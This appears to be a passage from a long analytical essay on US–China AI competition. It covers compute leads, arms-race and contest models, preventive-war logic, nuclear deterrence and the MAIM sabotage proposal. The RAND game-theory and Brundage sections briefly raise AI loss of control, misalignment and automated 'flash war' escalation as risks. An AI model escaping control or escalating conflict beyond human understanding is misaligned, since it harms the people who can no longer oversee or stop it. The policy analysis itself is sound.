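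However, the square law assumes that every aircraft can attack any enemy aircraft at any time. If they fight separate duels instead, strength grows only in proportion to numbers, and the better fighters win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950. Real battles fall between these two cases, so the cheaper force's victory is less certain than the example suggests. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) still argue that large numbers of "good enough" drones could help the United States defeat an enemy with larger forces.

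RAND's analysis of hiding and finding gives another reason to doubt that more compute decides battles. AI can direct decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's sensors. Combining many uncertain sensor readings into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that no known method always solves large cases quickly. If every extra decoy doubled the work, a tenfold compute lead would let the searching side handle about three more decoys. Approximate methods often do much better than the worst case, but no amount of compute recovers information the sensors never collected. Similarly, RAND expects armies to keep letting local units decide how to reach their commanders' goals, because front-line troops know things that headquarters does not.

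Gupta and Reddie take the argument for cheap systems furthest. They reject the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, which they call the "LLM Mirage". One of their examples is Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes nearly the opposite position, hypothesizing that compute tracks certain risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. Gupta and Reddie's cases show that small models can be dangerous, but not that large models add nothing. How much large models add probably differs between guidance and cyber operations.

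### Cyber operations

Scharre expects militaries to adopt AI fastest in cyberwarfare, because it takes place inside computers. An AI agent that finds software flaws doesn't need an airframe or a battery, and a cyber unit can start using a new model without retraining an army. A compute lead therefore translates into military use most directly in cyberwarfare.

WireScreen found that in January 2024 a unit of China's Cyberspace Force sought servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a program for cracking passwords. The work can be split among chips, so ten times as many chips can make ten times as many guesses a second. But each additional random character, chosen from the 95 on a keyboard, makes a password 95 times harder to guess. Against a target with strong passwords, a tenfold lead in chips therefore offsets only about half a character of password length. The lead helps much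 more against thousands of ordinary users with weak passwords.

Searching for unknown software flaws favours the larger force more clearly. Suppose two states search the same program for a flaw with equally capable agents, each with the same small chance of finding it in any hour. The state with ten times as many agents will find it first ten times out of eleven. It can then repair its own systems or break into its rival's. A better model would improve its chances further, and the best American models are still ahead in cybersecurity.

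If a program has 100 flaws and one state has a tenfold compute lead, the weaker state should still find about nine of the flaws first, and an attacker may need only one. The lead would therefore help the stronger state attack many targets, but it would not make that state's own networks safe.

AI could give cyber defenders an advantage over attackers, according to RAND. Today an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a system that the defender must protect entirely. If developers used AI to remove most weaknesses before releasing a program, attackers would have fewer to find, and a state with plentiful compute could check more of its code. But old software would remain in use for years, and an attacker who took over the AI that monitors a network could gain access to the whole network. The outcome also depends on whether hospitals, power companies and military suppliers install the patches,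 which chips alone can't ensure.

A successful cyberattack could affect the rest of a war. Probasco and colleagues describe a PLA doctrine, system destruction warfare, that aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems. Cyber operations are one way to strike them. If they worked, enemy ships and aircraft with no advanced AI on board could lose the information they need to fight. A lead in data-centre compute would then have become a military advantage without the slow process of building new weapons.

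## How a compounding lead changes an arms race

A government that sees a rival gaining military strength from its chips can build up its own compute, negotiate, or give up trying to keep pace. Models of arms races differ in their predictions about the effects of a growing lead, largely because each model includes only some of these responses.

### Build-ups that react to each other

The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described a race between two countries with a pair of equations:

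dx/dt = ay − mx + g and dy/dt = bx − ny + h.

Here x and y are the two countries' stocks of arms. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly each country builds in response to its rival's stock, and m and n measure how strongly the burden of its own stock holds it back. The constants g and h represent each country's grievances and ambitions, which would lead it to arm even against an unarmed rival. Richardson tried the model on military spending before the First World War. *Lewis F Richardson*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), cites some evidence that such models describe military spending by India and Pakistan well.

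The two stocks level off if mn is greater than ab, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions. If a and b are 0.5, and m and n are 0.8, then mn is 0.64 and ab is 0.25, so the race settles. With g and h both equal to 1, it settles at 3.3 units on each side.

Self-feeding growth counteracts the burden. If x is compute, and each unit helps produce another 0.4 units a year through better research or reinvested profits, the first equation gains a term of +0.4x, which cancels half of the −0.8x. If the same happens on the other side, m and n are both effectively 0.4, so mn is 0.16, which is less than 0.25, and neither build-up levels off. In the long run, both stocks grow by about 10 per cent a year. Compute may also be less of a burden than missiles to begin with, because data centres earn money from customers.

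A race can become unstable in this way even if no lead compounds. A feedback of 0.4x corresponds to φ = 1 in the growth model above, where a larger stock does not raise the percentage growth rate. If φ is 2, the outcome depends on the two sides' starting stocks. With a feedback of 0.02x² for one country and 0.02y² for the other, the race settles at 5 units each if both start below 10, but runs away if both start above 10. Raising g and h from 1 to 1.2 removes the resting point, so the race runs away wherever it starts.

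If only the leader has the feedback, m falls to 0.4 but n stays at 0.8. The race still settles, because mn is 0.32, which is more than 0.25, but the leader ends up with 18.6 units of arms and the follower with 12.9. The follower has almost four times as many arms as before, purely because it is reacting to the leader.

Richardson's equations put no upper limit on arms. *AI Sovereignty* expects AI growth to follow an S-shaped curve because of shortages of electricity, water, skilled workers and accelerators, so even an unstable race would eventually level off, though perhaps at a very high level. A country might also try to damage its rival's supplies of these inputs instead of adding to its own. The countries in Richardson's model respond only to what their rivals have today, and cannot look ahead, bargain or despair.

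The equations also don't show whether a race ends in war. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) call the evidence mixed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Early statistical studies found that war was more common after rapid build-ups. Later work found no such link for brief bursts of arming, races involving nuclear weapons or races between bitter rivals. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an unstable race between them might be ruinously expensive without making war more likely.

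### Whether the competition is an arms race

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for AI in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon like a missile or a tank, and that military competition over it does not meet the traditional definition. Countries may instead be racing to adopt AI across their economies, which could matter more than a race in weapons. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land.

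In Richardson's equations, a and b measure how strongly each side builds in response to the other, so both have to be well above zero for a build-up to count as an arms race. If American cloud companies buy chips to serve customers, they would buy most of them even if China bought none. Both countries' compute could then grow explosively without an arms race, so the size of the American build-up is weak evidence of one. Export controls are better evidence, because the United States designed them in response to China.

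Calling the competition an arms race can also change how governments behave. Scharre warns that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, which could cause accidents and unintended escalation. A government also cannot easily tell how much of a rival's commercial compute will serve its armed forces, so it may react to all of it. A competition between companies could therefore become an arms race without either government planning one.

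### When mutual restraint can hold

Governments can see where a race is heading and may prefer to stop it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when they could. Two countries each choose between a cautious approach to AGI and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, q, of being first.

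A country gains by accelerating alone if (0.5 − q)(A − B) > c. The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much more winning is worth than the second prize. The table gives one country's expected payoff for three combinations of risk and second prize, assuming A is 100 and q is 0.3.

| Shared cost c | Second prize B | Both cautious | Accelerating alone | Cautious alone | Both accelerate |
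|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 18 | 20 | 60 | 58 | 26 | 42 |
| 18 | 5 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 15.5 | 34.5 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual caution to mutual acceleration. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost rises to 18, a country does worse by accelerating alone than under mutual caution, so neither gains by breaking an agreement to be cautious. However, each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. This is a coordination game, and the main obstacle to mutual caution is mistrust.

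A compounding lead makes coming second worth less, because the loser falls further behind every year. In the bottom row, cutting the second prize from 20 to 5 turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma, though the danger is the same. Distillation makes coming second worth more, because the follower can copy the winner's models.

Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability p. If each country has to stick to one approach throughout, mutual caution holds when

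((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − q)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what a country gains in each round without AGI if both are cautious, and F is what it gains by accelerating alone. With the figures in the top row, the second bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, C needs to exceed F by only 0.67, but if the chance is 50 per cent, C needs to exceed F by 6. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems nearer. A compounding lead makes it harder still, because a country that accelerates early can reinvest its gains, which raises F.

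Two countries can sustain restraint by each threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach. This can work if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries gain more per round from mutual caution than from mutual acceleration. It also requires each country to be able to detect the other's breaches.

A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about repeated play. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round they sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. In both RAND models, restraint therefore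 depends heavily on how dangerous governments think AGI is. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments agree about this, but real governments may not.

The payoffs in Abraham and colleagues' model are also the same for both countries, whereas a chip leader has better odds than its rival. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026) considers unequal odds. Suppose a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good. Then building AI alone is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 10 per cent, whatever a country's chances in a race. But the odds affect whether a country wants an agreement. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and chips give the leader an 80 per cent chance of winning, it prefers a race to a mutual halt whenever the risk is below about 6 per cent. A leader in that position would refuse even an agreement that inspectors could verify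 perfectly, and its rival, which would gladly sign, has little to offer in return.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant that racing may be the best reply to a rival that is certain to race, but argue that the rival's choice is not certain and that racing makes the rival more likely to race too. In the top row of the table, a country that accelerates hopes to move from 60 to 66, but it falls to 50 if its acceleration provokes the other country to follow. The argument is strongest when the rival is undecided and weaker if the rival has already committed to racing for other reasons.

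### Distant followers and close rivals

In Richardson's model, the follower arms more as the leader grows. Economists often use a different model of contests, in which a larger advantage leads both sides to spend less. Rivals spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effective effort. If the leader gets θ times as much effective effort from each dollar as the follower does, both spend a fraction θ/(1 + θ)² of the prize's value. Two equal rivals each spend 25 per cent, but if one has a tenfold advantage, each spends about 8 per cent. The follower spends less because it would probably lose anyway, and the leader can then spend less too.

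This effect, known as discouragement, suggests that a compounding lead should eventually calm a race. But by the same reasoning, rivals race hardest early on, when they are close, and compounding raises the stakes of that phase. In the growth model with φ = 2 and k = 0.02, a country that starts with 11 units against its rival's 10 is 83 per cent ahead after four years. With φ = 1, it would still be 10 per cent ahead. If leads compound, two evenly matched countries therefore have good reason to compete for a small lead that would otherwise hardly matter.

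Close rivals may also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in capability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. The AI works with probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

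If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next team. If e is 0.8 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 per cent risk of disaster. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, for an expected payoff of about 0.05. Letting the leader win has an expected payoff of 0.25 × 0.2, also 0.05, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.6, the leader can raise its safety to 0.75.

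More knowledge of capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a 42 per cent risk of disaster if both capabilities are public, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even that. When capabilities are private, only weak teams choose low safety, so a team with low safety wins only if both are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams also choose low safety if their capabilities are close. But public capabilities are sometimes safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if they are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

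Skimping on safety may decide who wins when teams have similar hardware. If hardware makes large differences in capability possible, a team gains relatively little by skimping, and the risk falls.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model, because the better research team does not always win. They call a race more decisive when a small lead raises the chance of winning by more. In their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, private information becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6.

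They illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The space race shows what can happen when states know they are close. After the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme and reached orbit four months later. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil, which had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but knew how far behind they were, chose not to race.

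These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, and the missile race fits it only up to 1961. The United States knew in 1961 that it was ahead, yet it kept building and had over 1,000 missiles by 1965. The Soviet Union knew it was behind, but instead of giving up it built missiles rapidly after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and had roughly caught up by around the end of the decade. Richardson's model describes both reactions better than discouragement does.

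Enmity may explain the difference. Argentina and Brazil could tolerate being behind, while Soviet leaders thought they might lose their country if they were. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, finds that a laggard waits until it catches up with the leader before using a risky technology, if the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the results by saying that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

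### The dispute over speed

If close races are dangerous, governments might want to get through them quickly or slow them down. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, contains an argument for each.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Between 1945 and 1962, similar uncertainty about each other's capabilities and intentions led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises. A faster and more open race would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help leaders misread each other less often, for example by forecasting how a blockade could escalate.

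Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers speed itself the danger. In 2023, AI companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks to test a model. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may each relax their safeguards if others do. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening. Cold War governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

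Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect different timelines. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of ambiguity that racing could shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, so racing would save little time, and every month saved would shorten an already brief period for testing.

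Kreps's argument also depends on the race being both fast and open, but competition gives companies and governments reasons to keep their progress secret. She acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that does not. Openness is also risky if the rivals turn out to be close and a small lead decides the race. Brundage's argument is stronger when the race is close, while Kreps's proposal for more openness makes most sense when one side is well ahead.

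Chips are the easiest part of the race to observe. Kreps suggests tracking compute and energy use, and Brundage points out that large clusters need visible construction and a lot of power. Epoch AI's satellite-based estimate of Huawei's Horinger site shows that outsiders can already do some of this tracking. Algorithms are much easier to hide, so a rival may see the American chip lead clearly and still fear a secret software advance, much as the United States feared Soviet missiles that did not exist.

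Other researchers at RAND want to make the outcome depend less on who is ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than trying to win the race or restrict its pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. In the payoff table, resilience raises the value of coming second, which weakens the incentive to accelerate.

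### What the American chip lead does to the race

China is far behind in chips but only slightly behind in models. In the contest described above, equal rivals each spend 25 per cent of the prize's value. If an eightfold lead in chips decided the contest, each side would spend about 10 per cent. But the best Chinese models are only about three months behind on general tests, which corresponds to a twofold gap in effective compute. At that ratio, each side would spend 22 per cent.

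The chip lead will therefore calm the race only if chips come to determine who wins. Better methods now contribute more to AI progress than additional compute does, and followers can copy many of those methods. China has largely been able to work around the chip gap, so it has little reason to be discouraged by it. That could change if Chinese companies lost access to distillation, or if the number of AI models a country can run at once came to matter more than the quality of its best model.

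Even a decisive chip lead calms a race only if the follower can accept second place. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with an advantage of 0.4 can be completely safe if enmity is 0.4, but chooses a safety level of only 0.5 if enmity is 0.8. Compounding widens the gap, which calms the race, but it also makes losing worse, which intensifies it. In the contest model, a tenfold lead reduces spending to a third of what equal rivals would spend, but tripling the value of the prize would cancel that reduction.

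The leader's promises therefore matter as much as the size of its lead. A follower can accept falling behind if it expects to remain secure and share in the benefits of AI. But if it expects the leader to dominate it and sees no way to catch up, it may look for ways to stop the leader by force.

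## Whether a growing lead invites a first strike

War destroys things both sides want, so in principle there is always a peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. States that expect to fall behind sometimes fight anyway. One of the main explanations is a commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so a declining state may prefer war now.

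### A promise nobody can enforce

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a rising state that tries to appease a rival that is still stronger. The rising state may have to promise concessions over many years, but by the time most of them fall due, it will be strong enough to refuse, and no court can enforce the promise. The rival foresees this and fights while its odds are good. This can happen even if neither state is reckless or misinformed. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, both states would prefer a guarantee to war, but they know it would be worthless once the rising state dominates.

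A simple model helps estimate how large a shift in power must be to invite a first strike. Suppose two states are dividing stakes worth 1 this year and 1 next year, and a war this year would settle the division for both years. The declining state would win with probability p this year and p − Δ next year. War would do damage worth c to the declining state and r to its rival. A gain next year is worth only δ times the same gain this year.

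If the declining state attacks now, it expects p(1 + δ) − c. If it holds back, the rival can give it at most the whole of this year's stakes, worth 1. Next year the rival could get 1 − p + Δ − r by fighting, so it will leave the declining state no more than p − Δ + r. The declining state therefore attacks if

p(1 + δ) − c > 1 + δ(p − Δ + r),

which simplifies to

δΔ > 1 − p + c + δr.

The left side is the power the declining state expects to lose, discounted by a year. The right side is what the rival can offer to keep the peace. It consists of the part of this year's stakes that the declining state could not expect to win by fighting, plus the costs both sides avoid by not fighting.

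Suppose p is 0.6, both costs are 0.05 and δ is 0.95, so the right side is 0.4975. The declining state attacks if it expects its odds to fall by 0.55, which makes the left side 0.5225, but not if it expects them to fall by 0.3, which makes the left side 0.285.

| Expected fall in odds (Δ) | Value of attacking now | Best credible peace offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.33 | Peace |
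| 0.55 | 1.12 | 1.10 | War |

Even in the bottom row, a deal could leave both states better off than fighting. The two years' stakes are worth 1.95 in total. Fighting gives the declining state 1.12 and the rival 0.73, while a deal could give them 1.17 and 0.78. But the deal requires the rival to hand over 0.18 next year, when it would need to concede only 0.10 to avoid a war. The declining state has no reason to believe that the rival will hand over more than that.

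### Why speed matters more than the size of the lead

Powell's own model lets the two states divide the stakes every year without end, and war destroys a fraction d of them. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, a sudden shift leads to war when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, a shift of just over 0.11 is enough to invite a first strike. This threshold is much lower than in the two-year example because one year of concessions cannot make up for a permanently weaker position.

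In this model, whether the declining state strikes first depends on how far power shifts in one period. A fall of 0.55 in a single year is far above the threshold. Spread evenly over ten years, the same fall is 0.055 a year, which is small enough that the rising state can offer concessions each year that keep its rival from attacking.

A country facing a constant lead gains nothing by fighting early. If the United States has eight times China's compute this year and expects the same ratio in ten years, China's odds of winning a war do not worsen while it waits. A compounding lead could give China a motive to strike first, provided the extra compute quickly turns into military strength.

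A large existing lead may even weaken the trailing state's motive to strike first, since a state with poor odds has little left to lose by waiting. In the two-year example, a state with less than about a 56 per cent chance of winning would never attack, even if it expected to be helpless a year later. With an endless future and a war that destroys a tenth of the stakes, the minimum chance of winning needed to make an attack worthwhile falls to about 11 per cent.

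Suppose, for example, that each country's chance of winning a war equalled its share of the two countries' compute. As the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's rises from 1 to 8, the follower's chance falls by 39 points, from 50 to 11 per cent. As the ratio rises from 8 to 64, it falls by less than 10 points. Compounding would then be most dangerous while the rivals were still close, and the United States and China would already be past that stage. The real chance of winning depends far more on missiles, ships and geography than on compute, so the example illustrates how the danger could change as a lead grows but can't be used to estimate how large it is.

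A constant lead can still be dangerous in a crisis. Powell shows that shifts in power also explain pre-emptive attacks, which a state launches because it thinks its rival is about to attack. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so lets power shift against it. Suppose a state's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if its rival does, and war destroys a fraction d of the stakes. No settlement is safe if 2f(1 − d) is greater than d. If war destroys a tenth of the stakes, this condition is met when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. If AI agents could disable an enemy's networks in the first hour of a war, both sides would have this reason to strike first.

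Powell describes another motive for attacking, which can arise even without a shift in power. A state may prefer to gamble on eliminating a threat if the alternative is to pay for deterrence forever. A race in compute that never levels off would raise the cost of deterrence every year.

### Which side would attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start a preventive war than a state trying to prevent one. This makes the leader the more likely attacker, although the follower is the more obvious candidate because it might try to stop the leader from developing AGI. They built a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and considered three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to an attack. They judge the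 probability of war to be low overall.

The newsletter Import AI discusses another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and identifies the beliefs that make an attack most likely. Leaders would have to expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military gains quickly, and believe that whoever reached it first would stay ahead.

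These beliefs fit the inequality well. Explosive growth and decisive weapons make Δ large, and rapid change concentrates it in a short period. Durability matters because a follower that expects to catch up in a year has good reason to wait. Someone who doubts any one of these beliefs should see much less reason to attack.

The inequality also suggests why a monopolist might be more dangerous than a follower. Suppose a state that alone has AGI would win a war with probability 0.9 today, but only 0.5 once its rival has copied the technology. With the same costs as before, it attacks if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.21, and here the expected fall is 0.4. A follower whose chance will fall from 0.4 to zero faces the same loss, but it would attack only if it expected a fall of more than 0.73, which is impossible when it starts at 0.4. The follower's threshold is higher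 because it would probably lose a war fought today.

A shrinking lead can also cause a war. Distillation and copying reassure the follower, but they also make the leader expect to lose its advantage soon. Both sides lack a motive for preventive war only if they both expect the lead to stay the same.

A follower may also have better options than attacking. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting that it could put the technology to use faster. Stealing American research would then help China more than disrupting it. China's models are only a short time behind American ones, which makes this strategy plausible for now.

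Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, is more pessimistic. He thinks that if only one country developed superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), it would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough of a lead to impose its will on all rivals. Countries normally punish a state that breaks a treaty by cutting trade or military cooperation, but by definition they could not restrain a state with a decisive advantage, so its earlier promises would not bind it. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance of such an advantage was below 10 per cent, mainly because an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons is so hard to destroy.

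### Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, the political scientist whose work Powell builds on, agrees with that reader. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that neither today's AI models nor superintelligence will free any country from the threat of nuclear destruction.

He starts with how nuclear weapons changed war. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could inflict the greatest harm on its population, so a country's safety depended on the size of its forces and the economy supporting them. A nuclear-armed state can destroy its enemy's cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, a country that used AI to multiply its output still could not conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

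AI could change this only by letting a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, or by letting it stop almost every weapon the enemy launched in return.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 per cent, there would be an 18 per cent chance that at least one survived. Fearon doubts that any AI could estimate the odds reliably, since there would be no real data to test its forecast against.

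The defender can also make its weapons harder to find. It can deploy decoys, or hide weapons in orbit or on the seabed. It can choose where to move its launchers by tossing a coin in private, which no attacker, however intelligent, can predict without information about the toss. One of Fearon's colleagues suggested that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

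An attacker could try to disable the enemy's command system with a cyberattack instead of finding every launcher. Fearon argues that nuclear forces already work largely without outside network connections, and that governments could isolate them further. Even if an attack disabled communications, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

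Missile defence looks harder still. Hypersonic missiles can change course at random, and decoys give the defender more objects to track. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other routes. Russia responded to American missile defence partly by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon also asks why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices, when smugglers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

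He concedes that an AI that could control people's minds would defeat all of this, though he notes that nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. His argument also depends on defenders responding in time, and some of their responses would be dangerous. For example, a state that feared interference with its missiles' communications could program them before launch to need no further contact, but its leaders could not call them back after launch.

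Fearon's case bears on the commitment problem. If nuclear weapons protect a state however far it falls behind in compute, a growing American lead does not bring that state closer to conquest, so Δ is small. Nuclear weapons also make war more destructive. In Powell's long-run model, if a war would destroy half of what the two states are fighting over, an expected decline could make all-out war worthwhile only if Δ were greater than 1, which is impossible.

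In smaller conflicts, better targeting could still help a state seize territory that its enemy does not consider vital. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack that disables American forces early in a war over Taiwan. He compares war between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation. The outcome depends on how much each side cares as well as on how strong it is. He also considers reciprocal fear in a crisis more likely than a planned nuclear strike. Even a modest improvement in one side's ability to find launchers could add to that fear.

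### What leaders believe

A rival has to accept Fearon's argument to be reassured by it. Mueller stresses that leaders decide whether to attack based on what they believe and expect about AI, whatever the technology can actually do. A government could attack because it thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail, even if it was wrong.

Mueller does not conclude that war is likely. He notes that hostility between states has always been common but wars are rare, and that leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. A major war between great powers is the easiest kind to deter because its costs are obvious. He worries more about small attacks. Saboteurs might damage a power line, corrupt a model or assassinate a researcher, and their government could hope to avoid blame. Threatening retaliation does little to deter an attacker that expects to stay hidden. A limited attack could still grow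 into a war if the victim traced it.

China's present beliefs seem fairly reassuring. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But according to the same paper, China is likely to follow American projects closely, since American security is probably too weak to prevent spying. If the technology began to bring a decisive advantage, Chinese leaders might find out quickly and change their minds.

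Better information does not always make war less likely. Delaney expects more openness about AI capabilities to help on balance, because states bargain badly when they disagree about their relative strength. But he acknowledges that a country might learn something that frightens it. Powell describes a case of this kind from the 1930s, when Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, then went to war once it was convinced that no acceptable concession would satisfy him.

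American leaders affect these beliefs by how they describe the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, the United States has a reason to race, but China has an equally strong reason to stop it by force. If it would bring no such advantage, the military case for racing disappears. The argument is weaker against people who want to race for economic benefits or a modest military edge, since neither would threaten China's survival. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do in war. He admits that Washington has little control over exaggerated claims, because AI companies use them to attract investment.

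### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed using the temptation to strike as a deterrent. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres.

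Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so any great power would act before its rival built one. If every state knows this, none should dare to try to build one. They compare the result to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

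A first strike on a rival's data centres is conceivable because they are large, fixed and, like Huawei's Horinger site, visible from space. Training a leading model takes months, which gives a saboteur time to act. An attack on a data centre could also kill far fewer people than an attack on a city, so the attacker might hope to avoid nuclear retaliation.

Sabotage would delay a rival only briefly, however. Even destroying nine-tenths of its compute would set it back by less than ten months, according to the conversion formula given earlier. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly to hold its rival back for longer. An attack on a data centre would also not reliably destroy a finished model, because a model with a trillion parameters fits on an ordinary hard drive at one byte per parameter, and its owners can keep copies elsewhere.

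Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, reject the proposal. Their first objection, as Mazarr restates it, is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even if a saboteur needed to stop only the leading project, as a supporter of MAIM could answer, a company that lost its main site could move its next training run to one of many others, because a site far smaller than the largest data centres can train a leading model.

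Rehman and his co-authors also ask when a state would attack. An army crossing a border is a clear signal, but progress towards superintelligence has no such obvious line, and spies are unlikely to provide evidence good enough to justify a war. A state that waits for certainty may wait too long, because a rival that reaches superintelligence first might be able to block the attack. Each side would therefore have a reason to hurry and hide its work, which the threat of attack is meant to discourage. They fear that constant suspicion would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

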